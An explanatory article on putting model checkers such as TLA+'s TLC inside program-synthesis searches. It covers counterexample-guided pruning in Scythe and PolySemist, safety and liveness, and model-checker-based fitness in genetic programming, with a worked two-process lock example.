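# Using model checkers such as TLA+'s TLC to reject unsafe programs during learned program search

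## What does it mean to put a model checker inside a program search?

Program synthesis automatically constructs a program from a description of what it should do. Most methods work by search. A generator proposes a candidate, a test accepts or rejects it, and the search continues until a candidate passes or the search reaches a set limit. The generator may be an enumerator that lists expressions in order of size, an evolutionary algorithm, a trained policy or a language model. The test is often a set of worked examples, which covers only the cases someone thought to include.

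A model checker tests a program more strictly by exploring every state that a model of the program can reach and reporting any run that breaks a stated property. Engineers use model checkers mostly on concurrent and distributed systems, where several processes act at once and an error may appear only when events happen in an unusual order. Ordinary testing can easily miss that order, but a model checker tries every order if the model is small enough to explore fully. When a program search includes a model checker, a candidate counts as a solution only if the checker has run and found no violation.

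People use the phrase "learned controller" for two different things. One is a trained policy that steers the search, for example by choosing which gap in a program to fill next. A poor policy of this kind wastes time, but it cannot make the checker accept an unsafe program as long as the specification (a precise, formal statement of what the program may and must do) is right. The other is a trained policy that runs a system, such as a neural network that moves a robot arm. This policy is itself the candidate being checked, and a mistake in it is a mistake in how the system behaves.

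### Describing a system in TLA+

TLA+ is a language for describing systems whose state changes in discrete steps, and TLC is its standard model checker. Leslie Lamport designed the language on top of temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli had introduced in 1977 as a way to describe how systems behave over time. In *Specifying Systems*, Lamport (2002) defines a state as an assignment of values to variables and an execution as a sequence of states. A description of a system specifies which sequences count as correct executions.

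A small lock shows how this works. Two processes share a resource that only one of them may use at a time. Each process is either idle or critical, which means that it is using the resource. A shared variable, `lock`, holds 0, 1 or 2 and starts at 0. In TLA+ the core of the system looks like this:

```
Init     ==  /\ mode = [i \in {1, 2} |-> "idle"]
             /\ lock = 0

Enter(i) ==  /\ mode[i] = "idle"
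             /\ h(lock)
             /\ mode' = [mode EXCEPT ![i] = "critical"]
             /\ lock' = g(lock)

Exit(i)  ==  /\ mode[i] = "critical"
             /\ mode' = [mode EXCEPT ![i] = "idle"]
             /\ lock' = 0

Next     ==  \E i \in {1, 2} : Enter(i) \/ Exit(i)

Safe     ==  ~(mode[1] = "critical" /\ mode[2] = "critical")
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `~` means "not" and `\E` means "there exists". `Init` describes the starting state. `Enter` and `Exit` are actions, which are formulas that relate the state before a step to the state after it. An unprimed variable stands for its value before the step, and a primed one, such as `lock'`, stands for its value after. The unprimed lines at the top of an action form its guard, the condition that must hold for the step to be possible. `Next` combines the actions into one formula that covers every step the system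 may take. `Safe` is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. Here, the condition is that the two processes are never both critical.

TLA+ users often call the whole text a specification. It is clearer to use that word only for the requirement, here `Safe`, and to call the rest the model, because the search changes the model but not the requirement.

The search here changes only `h` and `g`, which the text uses but does not define. They are called holes, and a program with holes is called a sketch. The hole `h` determines, for each value of the lock, whether a process may enter. The lock has three possible values, with two possible answers for each, so `h` can be filled in 2³ = 8 ways. The hole `g` gives the new value of the lock for each old value, so it can be filled in 3³ = 27 ways. Together they give 8 × 27 = 216 candidate programs, some of them safe and some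 not.

### How TLC finds a bad run

TLC's creators wanted it to catch wrong invariants before anyone tried to prove them. They had spent two person-years on a protocol that keeps a multiprocessor's memory caches consistent, producing 1,900 lines of TLA+ and about 6,000 lines of proof. Lamport credits Yuan Yu with writing TLC while "ignoring my warnings that it would never be practical".

The procedure, which Yu, Manolios and Lamport described in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (1999), is short:

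1. TLC computes every state that satisfies `Init`, checks the invariant in each, and places these states in a queue and in a record of states seen.
2. It takes the state at the front of the queue and computes every state that a single step of `Next` can produce from it. If there are none, TLC reports a deadlock, unless the user has switched that check off.
3. It looks up each of these successors in the record. If a successor is new, TLC checks the invariant there. A failure ends the run with an error report. Otherwise TLC records the new state, with a pointer to the state it came from, and adds it to the back of the queue.
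4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

The queue makes the search breadth-first, so TLC checks every state one step from the start before any state two steps away. When it finds a bad state, it follows the pointers back to the start and prints the whole run as a counterexample. No shorter counterexample exists, although Yu and colleagues guarantee this only when TLC uses a single worker thread.

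Take the candidate in which `h` is always true and `g` is always 0. Any idle process may enter at any time, and entering leaves the lock at 0. TLC starts from the single initial state, finds that either process can enter, and one level further down finds a state that violates `Safe`:

| Step | Action | Process 1 | Process 2 | lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | idle | idle | 0 |
| 1 | Enter(1) | critical | idle | 0 |
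| 2 | Enter(2) | critical | critical | 0 |

Now let `h` be true only when the lock is 0, and let `g` always be 1. From the start, either process can enter, which sets the lock to 1 and keeps the other out. The only possible next step is for the process inside to exit, which leads back to the start. TLC finds three reachable states, `Safe` holds in all of them, the queue empties, and the candidate passes.

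Errors in larger models can look just as simple once TLC has found them. In *Specification and Verification With the TLA+ Trifecta*, Konnov, Kuppe and Merz (2022) modelled a group of nodes that send one another work and a mechanism that must detect when all the work is finished. They deleted a single line, the guard that allows only an active node to send a message. TLC returned a run in which a node sent a message after all nodes were inactive and the system had declared the work finished. With the guard restored, TLC checked all 4,097 reachable states for four nodes with at most three pending messages per node and found no violation.

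Apalache and TLAPS also work on TLA+ specifications. Apalache is a symbolic model checker that turns all runs up to a chosen length into one set of logical constraints and uses a solver to check whether any run breaks the property. TLAPS is a proof system that checks proofs the user writes, and these proofs can cover instances of every size.

### Safety and liveness

`Safe` is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. In Konnov and colleagues' model, the safety property is that the system never declares the work finished while some remains, and the liveness property is that once the work is finished, the system eventually declares it finished. A mechanism that never declares anything would satisfy the safety property but fail the liveness property.

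The difference has an exact form. Treat a property *L* as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives these definitions, in which σ[1..k] is the first *k* states of the run σ and a dot joins a finite run to a continuation:

- *L* is a safety property if, for every run σ outside *L*, there is a *k* such that σ[1..k]·ρ is outside *L* for every continuation ρ.
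- *L* is a liveness property if, for every finite run σ, there is a continuation ρ such that σ·ρ is in *L*.

A safety violation therefore always happens at a specific step. After the second step of the lock run above, nothing the processes do later can change that both were in their critical sections at the same time. No finite run can violate liveness, because the required event might still happen. A counterexample to liveness must therefore be infinite, and a checker usually shows it as a finite sequence of steps followed by a loop. Every property of runs combines a safety property and a liveness property, so a full specification generally needs both.

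The lock that passed the check has such a loop. Suppose the specification also required process 2 to enter eventually. Process 1 can enter and exit forever while process 2 stays idle. Whether this counts as a violation depends on fairness, an assumption about which steps a system cannot put off indefinitely. Weak fairness requires a step to occur if it stays possible without interruption. It does not rule out this loop, because process 2 loses the chance to enter each time process 1 takes the lock. Strong fairness requires a step to occur if it becomes possible infinitely often, so process 2 eventually enters. With no fairness assumption, TLA+ allows a run in which the whole system stops for good.

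Liveness is also harder to check. The first version of TLC could not do it. Later versions can, but Lamport advises users to leave it until they have found all the errors that invariants can reveal, because it is much slower. A search that calls the checker for every candidate repeats that slowdown each time. TLC can also miss liveness errors when the user makes a model finite. Lamport describes a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 forever, with the false requirement that it eventually equals 1. To make the model finite, the user has to cap the counter. Every run that TLC can then build gets stuck at the cap, which breaks the fairness assumption that the counter keeps moving. Since the requirement applies only to fair runs and none are left, TLC reports no error. Lamport's remedy is to give TLC a liveness property that is known to be false and check that it reports a violation.

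### The loop between generator and checker

Synthesis is harder than checking. An algorithm can always decide whether a given finite-state distributed system meets its specification, but no algorithm can, in general, find such a system from the specification alone. Sketches make synthesis more manageable because a person writes most of the program and the search fills the holes. The standard way to fill them is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

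Egolf, Schultz and Tripakis (2024), in *Efficient Synthesis of Symbolic Distributed Protocols by Sketching*, built a CEGIS tool called Scythe around TLC. Each hole in a Scythe sketch comes with a grammar, a set of rules that generates the expressions allowed there. A hole can stand for part of a guard, as `h` does, or for the new value of a variable, as `g` does. The loop goes as follows:

1. The generator produces a candidate that satisfies every pruning constraint gathered so far. At the start there are none.
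2. TLC checks the candidate on a finite instance, a version of the model with its parameters fixed, for example to three nodes.
3. If TLC finds no violation, the loop ends and returns the candidate.
4. If TLC finds a violation, it returns a counterexample.
5. The generator turns the counterexample into new pruning constraints, conditions that later candidates must meet before they reach TLC at all, and goes back to step 1. If no candidates remain, the sketch has no solution within its grammars.

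In the lock example, the loop might start with `h` always true and `g` always 0, receive the two-step run, and then try only candidates that cannot repeat it. With 216 candidates, the loop is hardly needed, since TLC could check every one. Realistic grammars can generate far more. Egolf and colleagues give the example of a hole that updates the set of nodes that have voted yes. Its grammar contains the empty set, the set holding just the current node and the existing set of votes, and it allows unions, intersections and differences of any expressions already formed. These rules generate infinitely many expressions. Calls to TLC also often take a lot of computation, so the value of the loop depends on how many candidates a single counterexample removes.

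### Four uses of the checker

CEGIS uses the checker to prune candidates during the search. Three other arrangements are common, and they differ mainly in how much of the checker's output returns to the generator.

When the checker is a final filter, it decides which of the generator's finished programs to keep, without sending anything back to the generator. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, used TLC this way on TLA+ that 25 open-weight language models wrote from English descriptions. With prompts that led the models through the parts of a TLA+ module, 56 of 650 attempts passed. With the other three styles of prompt, none did. Bisharat and colleagues attribute those zeros to faults such as missing modules and clashes between working directories, so the zeros are little evidence about the models. Anyone who uses a checker as a filter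 has to separate cases where TLC found a bad run from cases where TLC did not run properly, because a count of passes does not distinguish them.

A checker can also help with repair, because the generator can use the counterexample to revise its candidate. In *Specula* (2026), Cheng, Su and colleagues describe coding agents that write TLA+ models of existing software and revise them using counterexamples and other evidence. How much a counterexample helps depends on the task. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026), Cao, Wei and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an invariant strong enough to prove a commit protocol safe, and returned a counterexample after each failure. The model ran out of time after 44 attempts. Each attempt joined 13 to 26 conditions, and the counterexample did not show which one was wrong. When Cao and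 colleagues divided the work and asked the model to exclude specific bad states in each request, they had a working invariant after two calls. This was a single protocol, and the candidates were invariants rather than programs, but a search for programs with many interacting parts could well run into the same problem.

Finally, the verdict can serve as a training reward. Unlike repair, which changes one candidate, training adjusts the generator's parameters so that candidates like those that passed become more likely. The effect carries over to problems the checker has not yet been run on.

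### What rejection and acceptance establish

A rejection means that the model has at least one run that starts in a permitted initial state and breaks the specification. The counterexample proves this, and for the lock anyone can replay it by hand. One bad run with three nodes also refutes the whole protocol, because Egolf and colleagues count a protocol as correct only if all its instances are correct.

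When a model checker rejects a program, the program may not be at fault. Cheng and colleagues point out that a violation can come from a bug in the code, an error in the model, a wrong invariant or some mixture of these, so their system tries to reproduce each violation in the running software before counting it as a bug.

An acceptance is a claim about every run of the finite instance that TLC explored. For the lock, it covers the whole model, which has two processes and at most twelve states, but it would not be a proof for a version with three processes. Scythe's guarantee has the same limit, and Egolf and colleagues later used TLAPS to prove that the protocols they had synthesised were correct for any number of nodes.

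Acceptance also shows only that a candidate satisfies the listed properties. If `h` is false for every value of the lock, no process ever enters and `Safe` holds. TLC's deadlock check would flag this candidate because no step is possible from the start, but the candidate passes if that check is off and `Safe` is the only property checked.

A much smaller gap arises because TLC stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each state instead of the state itself. If two states share a fingerprint, TLC can skip one of them and still report that it has covered every state. The ideal probability that any given pair shares a fingerprint is 2⁻⁶⁴, and TLC prints an estimate of the overall risk when it finishes. Lamport considers the risk very small unless a model has billions of states.

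The details a model leaves out are usually a bigger worry. In one of Lamport's examples, a device puts data on one set of wires and uses another wire to signal that the data is ready. For simplicity, the model changes both in a single step. In a real circuit the voltages do not change at the same instant, so the ready signal must wait until the data has settled. An engineer working only from the model would not learn this, and could build a device that fails even though TLC had accepted the design.

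## How can one failed check rule out many programs?

Most sketches have far too many completions to check one at a time. *Synthesis of Distributed Protocols by Enumeration Modulo Isomorphisms* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2023) describes a sketch with about 2.5 trillion completions for the alternating-bit protocol, a simple textbook method for sending messages over an unreliable line. A search can still succeed because each counterexample lists the steps that led to the failure. Any other candidate that allows the same steps fails in the same way, so TLC never has to check it.

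Two tools apply this idea to TLA+. Egolf, Schultz and Tripakis built Scythe, a CEGIS tool, around TLC. Egolf and Tripakis (2025) tested its successor, PolySemist, on the same protocols in *Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction*. Both tools generate candidates by enumerating expressions from grammars. Neither contains a trained model, although Egolf and Tripakis call the part that proposes candidates the "learner". In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (March 2026) wrote that they knew of no other work that synthesises protocols in TLA+, and they chose PolySemist as the symbolic tool to compare with language models.

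### Turning a bad run into a constraint

Each hole in a sketch is an unknown function that belongs to one action and takes a fixed list of arguments. In the lock sketch, the guard hole `h` and the update hole `g` both belong to `Enter` and take `lock` as their only argument.

A counterexample to a safety property is a list of states, with an action between each state and the next. Suppose the run takes action A in state s. The failed candidate allows that step because every guard hole of A returns true in s and every update hole returns the value that appears in the next state. Changing any one of these results removes the step. The tool therefore writes one term for each result and joins all the terms with "or":

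```
for each step of the run, in which action A occurs in state s:
    h(s) ≠ true    for every guard hole h of A
    g(s) ≠ v       for every update hole g of A,
                   where v is the value g returned
```

The pruning constraint requires each later candidate to disable at least one step of the bad run or redirect that step to a different state. The parts of the model that a person wrote add no terms to the constraint, because the search cannot change them. If a bad run involves no holes, the constraint has no terms, so no candidate can satisfy it and the sketch has no solution.

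Take the lock candidate in which `h` is always true and `g` is always 0. It fails in two steps: process 1 enters, and then process 2 enters. The lock is 0 before each step, so both steps produce the same two terms:

> h(0) ≠ true or g(0) ≠ 0

A candidate violates this constraint only if h(0) is true and g(0) is 0. That holds for 4 of the 8 ways to fill `h` and 9 of the 27 ways to fill `g`, so the constraint removes 4 × 9 = 36 of the 216 candidates. TLC has checked only one of them, but the other 35 are also unsafe because each allows the same run.

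Now keep `h` always true but let `g` always be 1. The same two actions lead to the same failure, but the lock is now 0 before the first step and 1 before the second. The run depends on four separate results:

> h(0) ≠ true or g(0) ≠ 1 or h(1) ≠ true or g(1) ≠ 1

Only h(2) and g(2) are still free, so the failed check rules out 2 × 3 = 6 candidates. Each extra guard term in the bad run would halve that number, and each extra update term would divide it by three. Short counterexamples usually use fewer different hole results and so rule out more candidates, which is why it helps that TLC searches breadth-first and finds a shortest one. In a realistic sketch, a hole may have several arguments with many possible values, and a long run may rule out only close variants of the candidate that failed.

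### Deadlocks and loops

With `Safe` as the only requirement, 144 of the 216 lock candidates pass. In 108 of these, h(0) is false and no process ever enters. TLC's deadlock check catches them, but the constraint for a deadlock needs an extra term. A later candidate can avoid the deadlock by never reaching the stuck state, or it can make some action possible there. When `h` is always false, the system is stuck at the start and the run has no steps to disable. Only the added term remains:

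> h(0) ≠ false

This one failed check removes all 108 candidates.

Liveness failures allow further ways out, because fairness rules out some infinite runs. If a loop never takes an action that fairness would force, no fair run can follow the loop forever, so the loop is no longer a counterexample. PolySemist distinguishes four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the counterexample shows | Ways out besides disabling or redirecting a step of the run |
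|---|---|---|
| Safety | A run that reaches a forbidden state | None |
| Deadlock | A run to a state where no action is possible | Make an action possible in that state |
| Liveness | A run that ends in a loop without the required event | Make a strongly fair action possible somewhere in the loop, or a weakly fair action possible throughout it |
| Stuttering | A run to a state where the system can stay forever, although some action is possible | Make another fair action possible there, or redirect a fair action that leaves the state unchanged |

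Suppose the lock's specification also requires process 2 to enter eventually, and assumes only weak fairness. The candidate with `h` true only at 0 and `g` always 1 is safe, but process 1 can enter and exit forever while process 2 waits. The constraint from this loop is:

> h(0) ≠ true or g(0) ≠ 1 or (h(0) ≠ false and h(1) ≠ false)

The part in brackets would let process 2 enter at every point in the loop, including while process 1 is inside. Weak fairness would then force process 2 to enter. A candidate that satisfies the constraint this way still fails, because it violates `Safe`. The constraint removes 18 candidates, and the matching loop with g(0) equal to 2 removes another 18.

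The lock is small enough to count every case. Without the liveness requirement, 180 of the 216 candidates are bad, and eight failed checks are enough to rule them all out. With the requirement, every candidate is bad, and ten failed checks are enough to prove that the sketch has no solution. No candidate works because the lock returns to 0 after every exit, which leaves no record in the model of whose turn it is. Ensuring that process 2 gets its turn requires either adding a variable to record this or assuming strong fairness, under which the 36 remaining candidates all work.

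### Pruning too much or too little

Egolf and Tripakis define the quality of a constraint in relation to the counterexample that produced it:

- A constraint is under-pruning if some candidate satisfies it and still has that counterexample.
- It is over-pruning if some candidate violates it without having that counterexample.
- It is exact if it is neither.

Under-pruning slows the search, because TLC has to reject the missed candidates later. Over-pruning is more dangerous, because the search never sends an excluded candidate to TLC, so no later step can recover a correct candidate that the constraint excludes. In their 2023 paper, Egolf and Tripakis set two conditions for the set of candidates that a failed check removes. It must include the failed candidate, so that the search makes progress, and it must not include any correct one. If the number of candidates is finite, these conditions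 guarantee that the search ends and can find every correct candidate.

It is easy to break the second condition by ignoring fairness. *Automatic Completion of Distributed Protocols with Symmetry* (Alur, Raghothaman and colleagues, 2015) shows this with Peterson's algorithm, in which two processes raise flags when they want to enter a critical section and a variable called `turn` settles ties. The paper's sketch of the algorithm leaves two guards unknown, one for when a process keeps waiting and one for when it enters. One bad candidate makes both processes wait forever when both flags are up and `turn` names process 0. Alur and colleagues point out that forbidding both processes from waiting in that situation would be too strong, because waiting does no harm if an entry step is possible and fairness will force it to happen.

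A constraint that forbids waiting outright could rule out every solution. Alur and colleagues let the designer add known facts about the guards, such as that a process must always be able either to wait or to enter the critical section. If neither process may wait, both must be able to enter, but the mutual exclusion constraint forbids this. The search would then report that no solution exists, although Peterson's algorithm is one. The correct constraint also allows candidates in which a process waits, provided that a fair step into the critical section is possible.

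PolySemist's constraints for safety, deadlock and liveness failures are exact, whereas only the safety constraints are exact in Scythe. PolySemist's constraint for stuttering is under-pruning, because a candidate can satisfy it by making a fair action possible even if that action leaves the state unchanged and the system stuck. Egolf and Tripakis worked out an exact version but did not use it, because it added computation without enough benefit.

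A constraint can sometimes be stronger than the exact one and still be safe, because the exact constraint covers only one run. In the four-term constraint for the lock, g(1) ≠ 1 refers to the lock's value after both processes are already inside. Changing that value changes the run but does not prevent the failure. Without this term, the constraint would remove 18 candidates instead of 6. All 18 are unsafe, so it would lose no solutions, even though it counts as over-pruning by the definition above.

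Alur and colleagues derive constraints differently. They work backwards from the failure to find the condition under which the same sequence of actions can occur, whatever values the variables take along the way. For the lock, this gives:

> h(0) ≠ true or h(g(0)) ≠ true

This constraint removes all 72 unsafe candidates after one counterexample. It is valid here because two entries in a row are always a violation, whatever the lock contains. It is harder to handle because one unknown function now appears inside another, so the input that matters for `h` depends on the choice of `g`. Alur and colleagues leave such constraints to Z3, a general-purpose solver. Scythe and PolySemist use only terms that apply a hole to known values, so they remove fewer of the lock's candidates, but PolySemist's main improvement depends on knowing those values.

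### Avoiding redundant candidates

Egolf and Tripakis note that Scythe's pruning constraints can save hundreds of thousands of calls to TLC. But the generator still has to build every candidate and test it against the constraints, which they say can take too long.

Much of this work is redundant, because a grammar can produce many expressions with the same meaning, such as `x + y` and `y + x`. Equivalence reduction keeps one expression from each group of equivalent ones. The reduction grows with expression size, because enumerators build large expressions from smaller ones. An enumerator that discards `y + x` never builds any expression that contains it. Egolf and colleagues report that equivalence reduction often shrinks Scythe's search space by several orders of magnitude.

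In their 2023 work, Egolf and Tripakis removed a different kind of redundancy, in protocols represented as diagrams of states and transitions. If a sketch contains several blank states, swapping two of them gives a different diagram but the same protocol. With *n* interchangeable states, a protocol can appear in up to *n*! versions. Excluding these copies without comparing diagrams one by one made the search about 2 to 10 times faster on the alternating-bit protocol and on two-phase commit, which nodes use to agree whether to carry out a transaction.

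PolySemist goes further with interpretation reduction. An interpretation assigns a value to each symbol that a hole's grammar can use. The expressions `x` and `x + x` generally differ, but they are equal when x = 0. If x = 0 is the only input in the pruning constraints so far, no constraint can distinguish the two expressions, so PolySemist treats them as equivalent for now and keeps only one. When a counterexample introduces a new input, PolySemist also evaluates the expressions it has kept on that input, and new expressions count as different if they give different results there.

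For the lock, the list of inputs starts empty, so PolySemist would treat all fillings of `h` as equivalent, and likewise for `g`, leaving one combination to try. The two-term counterexample adds the input lock = 0, which divides the fillings of `h` into 2 groups and those of `g` into 3, giving 6 combinations. The four-term counterexample adds lock = 1, which increases the groups to 4 and 9, giving 36 combinations. PolySemist would have to distinguish all 216 combinations only if a counterexample also involved lock = 2.

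This method would lose solutions if the list of inputs were incomplete. Egolf and Tripakis give the example of a grammar that generates `x`, `x + 1`, `(x + 1) + 1` and so on, with the requirement that the result not be 0 when x = 0. `x` fails this requirement and `x + 1` meets it. But with an empty list of inputs, `x + 1` looks equivalent to `x`, so the search would discard `x + 1` and end without a solution. PolySemist prevents this by keeping every input from the pruning constraints on the list. Expressions that agree on all these inputs satisfy the same constraints, so if the constraints exclude the expression PolySemist kept, they also exclude every expression it treated as equivalent to that one.

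### Reporting that no solution exists

Interpretation reduction also lets PolySemist stop when a sketch has no solution. In a finite instance, each variable has finitely many values, so the list of inputs eventually stops growing. If the grammar's expressions fall into finitely many groups on those inputs, the search eventually runs out of groups to try. Egolf and Tripakis prove that PolySemist always terminates under this condition, which all their test tasks meet.

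Suppose the grammar for `g` in the lock generates only `lock`, `lock + lock`, `lock + lock + lock` and so on. All of these equal 0 when the lock is 0, so entering never changes the lock. No candidate works, because if one process can enter, a second can follow it, and if none can, the system is deadlocked. A search that merges only expressions that are equal for every value would never finish, because each sum is different when the lock is 1. On the input lock = 0, however, all the sums belong to a single group, so PolySemist would need two counterexamples, one for safety and one for deadlock, to exclude both possible values of h(0) and report that no solution exists.

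If every candidate fails with three nodes, none can be correct for all numbers of nodes, so the sketch has no general solution. A candidate that passes with three nodes, however, can still fail with four, as some of Scythe's protocols did.

### Speed

Egolf and Tripakis compared PolySemist with Scythe on 171 solvable tasks from seven protocols. The protocols were two-phase commit, a consensus protocol, two kinds of lock, a key-value store that divides its data among nodes, and two versions of Raft reconfiguration. Raft keeps copies of a log in agreement across a group of servers, and reconfiguration changes which servers belong to the group. They ran each tool five times on each task, with a one-hour limit, and reported the fastest run. PolySemist was faster on 160 tasks. Scythe was faster on the other 11, but by more than ten seconds on only two, both of which used a variation of the consensus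 sketch.

On the tasks that both tools solved, PolySemist was about 3.5 times faster overall, taking about 9,000 seconds in total compared with about 32,000 for Scythe. On some tasks it was at least 100 times faster. The totals exclude the tasks on which Scythe timed out in all five runs, including one that PolySemist solved in 18 seconds. The comparison comes from researchers who worked on both tools, and it is weak evidence of how either would perform on very different protocols.

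Egolf and Tripakis tested PolySemist and Scythe on unsolvable sketches, which they made by introducing plausible user mistakes into solvable ones. They removed grammar rules, variables, actions or parameters, or altered the fixed conditions. PolySemist recognised 80 of the 123 resulting sketches as unsolvable, and Scythe recognised 16. Scythe succeeded only on sketches that both tools recognised in under ten seconds.

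| Original task | Unsolvable sketches | PolySemist recognised | Scythe recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 46 | 0 |
| Medium | 35 | 21 | 9 |
| Hard | 38 | 13 | 7 |

PolySemist reached the one-hour limit on the other 43 sketches, including most of the hard ones. The proof that it always ends gives no useful bound on how long it takes.

### What a person still has to supply

The tools fill the holes in a design that a person has largely worked out. The user must supply:

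- the variables, their types and their initial values;
- the actions, including every part of them that the search may not change;
- the holes, with the arguments and grammar for each one;
- a fixed value for each parameter, such as the number of nodes;
- the safety and liveness properties, with fairness assumptions;
- an explicit model of the environment, meaning everything outside the protocol that can affect it.

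A larger grammar is more likely to contain a solution, but it gives the enumerator more expressions to consider. Liveness and fairness matter more in synthesis than in ordinary checking, where people can learn a lot from safety alone. Alur and colleagues note that a synthesis tool that ignores liveness and fairness will typically return a trivial solution.

In PolySemist's most ambitious test, Egolf and Tripakis removed every guard and update from a distributed lock protocol. PolySemist found all six missing expressions (two guards and four updates) in 125 seconds, while Scythe timed out after an hour. Egolf and Tripakis call this synthesising the protocol "from scratch", but they still supplied the variables, initial states, two actions, grammars and properties. They are now investigating how to synthesise a protocol when the variables and actions are unknown.

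When PolySemist reports that no solution exists, the report is the same whatever the cause, so the user still has to find out why. The grammar may be too small, one of the fixed conditions may be wrong, or a variable, action or argument may be missing.

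## How can a pass-or-fail verdict guide a search that learns?

Scythe and PolySemist turn each counterexample into a constraint, so they don't need a measure of how close a rejected candidate came to working. An evolutionary algorithm or a neural network makes many small changes and keeps the ones that seem to help, so it needs a way to compare failures by how close they are to success, and an ordinary model checker doesn't provide one.

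In the earlier lock example, process 2 must eventually enter, assuming weak fairness. One candidate never lets any process in. Another admits only one process at a time, but process 1 can keep taking its turn forever. TLC rejects both, although the second is a much better starting point because it lacks only a record of whose turn it is.

Neural networks pose a further difficulty because training uses the slope of a score to work out how to change the network's weights, and a verdict has no useful slope. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the proposed program and its verdict unchanged, but occasionally it produces a different program and the verdict jumps. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for a slope by making the choices that led to a pass more probable, and verdicts can train language models in the same way. But that helps only once something passes. If one candidate in a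 billion is correct, the search may produce only failures, all with the same score.

### Grading the failures

A search without such guidance can still try every candidate. *Brief Announcement* (Bar-David and Taubenfeld, 2003) describes a tool that searches for mutual exclusion algorithms, which do the same job as the lock. The tool generates every algorithm that fits the user's parameters and sends those that pass some preliminary checks to a verifier. The generator then uses the verifier's results to optimise the enumeration. The tool found hundreds of new algorithms, but even for short ones it could have to reject hundreds of millions of incorrect candidates before finding a correct one. *Searching for Mutual Exclusion Algorithms Using BDDs*, from a similar project, identifies the explosion of the search space as the most serious problem with this approach.

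Katz and Peled (2008), in *Model Checking-Based Genetic Programming with an Application to Mutual Exclusion*, used genetic programming instead. This method keeps a population of programs, changes them at random and gives the higher-scoring ones a better chance of surviving. The score, called fitness, usually comes from running each program on test cases. Katz and Peled took it from a model checker. Because a two-valued score leaves little room for gradual improvement, their checker distinguishes four levels for each property:

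| Level | What the checker finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No run satisfies the property | 0 |
| 1 | Some run can reach a state after which a violation is unavoidable | 70 |
| 2 | A violation is always avoidable, and happens only if the bad choices never stop | 80 |
| 3 | Every run satisfies the property | 100 |

The levels describe how long a hostile scheduler, which picks the process that moves next, must keep making bad choices for the property to fail. At level 1 a finite number of choices is enough, while at level 2 the bad choices must continue forever.

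To find the level, the checker combines the program's states with an automaton that tracks the property, then divides the resulting graph into strongly connected components. These are groups of states in which every state can reach every other. An infinite run eventually stays inside one component. If a component with no way out contains no run that satisfies the property, every run that enters it violates the property. The program is then at level 0 if no other component contains a satisfying run, and at level 1 otherwise. If every component with no way out contains a satisfying run, the program is at level 2 if some run violates the property and at level 3 if none does.

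On this scale, the lock candidate that admits nobody scores 0 for the requirement that process 2 eventually enters. The other candidate scores 80 because process 2 can always still enter and starves only if the scheduler picks process 1 every time.

Katz and Peled had to add several rules to stop useless programs from scoring well. The property "a process that tries to enter eventually does" is vacuously true of a run in which the process never tries, so they graded only the runs in which it tries. They also ranked the properties from basic to advanced. If a program failed a property at one rank, every property at a higher rank scored 0, because an advanced property can hold just because a basic one is broken. Evolved programs also tend to fill up with useless code, so Katz and Peled subtracted 0.1 from the score for each element of the program.

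A program can still gain points by turning a deadlock into an endless loop that achieves nothing, because a deadlock scores slightly lower. Katz and Peled accepted this because the extra lines make a later mutation more likely to hit the part of the program that causes the deadlock.

### Mutating programs

The system stores each program as a tree. In the program `while (A[2] != 0) A[me] = 1`, `A` is an array of shared bits and `me` is the number of the process running the code. The `while` instruction sits at the top of the tree, with its condition on one branch and the assignment on the other. A mutation picks a point in the tree at random and does one of four things:

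- It replaces everything from that point down with new random code.
- It inserts a new instruction or expression above that point, for example a loop around an assignment.
- It replaces an instruction or expression with one of its own parts.
- It deletes everything from that point down.

For example, replacing the final `1` with `A[0]` changes only what the loop writes. Type rules ensure that every result is a legal program. Genetic programming traditionally also swaps pieces between programs, but Katz and Peled hardly used this because it can do more harm than good to small programs in which every line matters.

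The task was to write the code that two processes run just before and just after the critical section. Each search began with 150 random programs. In each of up to 2,000 iterations, the system picked 5 programs, made 150 new ones from them and kept 5 of the 155, favouring those with higher scores.

| Shared bits | Conditions allowed | Requirement | Successful runs | Programs tested per run (average) | Known algorithm found |
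|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simple | No deadlock | 40% | 156,600 | One-bit protocol |
| 3 | Simple | No starvation | 6% | 282,300 | Close to Dekker's algorithm |
| 3 | With "and" and "or" | No starvation | 7% | 271,950 | Peterson's algorithm |

At a 6% success rate, finding one solution takes about 17 runs on average, which comes to 4.7 million programs and a little under two hours at the speed Katz and Peled report. That is far fewer programs than the hundreds of millions in Bar-David and Taubenfeld's search, although the tasks were different. Unlike a finished enumeration, a failed run gives no information about whether a solution exists.

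The search for Dekker's algorithm shows what the grades contributed. Many runs first arrived at a program in which one process never gave way, so the other could starve. One such program scored 94.34, which is what six properties at 100, one at 80 and a length of 28 elements would give. A mutation then added a line that recorded which process had used the critical section last. Nothing read this record yet, so the line only cost the program about half a point for its extra length. A second mutation made a loop condition depend on the record, and the program became correct. With clearer variable names, it looks like this:

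```
want[me] := 1
while want[other] = 1:
    while last = me:
        want[me] := 0
    want[me] := 1
-- critical section --
last := me
want[me] := 0
```

A yes-or-no score would have ranked the starving program no higher than any other failure. A higher grade does not always mean that a program is closer to correct, though. In *MCGP*, a 2010 description of their tool, Katz and Peled write that the main challenge is to find a fitness score that tracks a candidate's distance from a correct program. The four levels are not guaranteed to do so. In their 2008 experiments, they also tried grades based on probabilistic and quantitative model checking, but those searches did not converge on solutions.

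### Evolving the test cases too

Most useful programs must work for any input or any number of processes, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is correct in every such case. *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (Katz and Peled, 2014) therefore uses the model checker as a very thorough test of one case at a time, and evolves the cases alongside the programs. The search favors programs that come close to satisfying the properties and cases that make programs fail. It keeps the cases that have exposed failures and checks new candidate programs against them.

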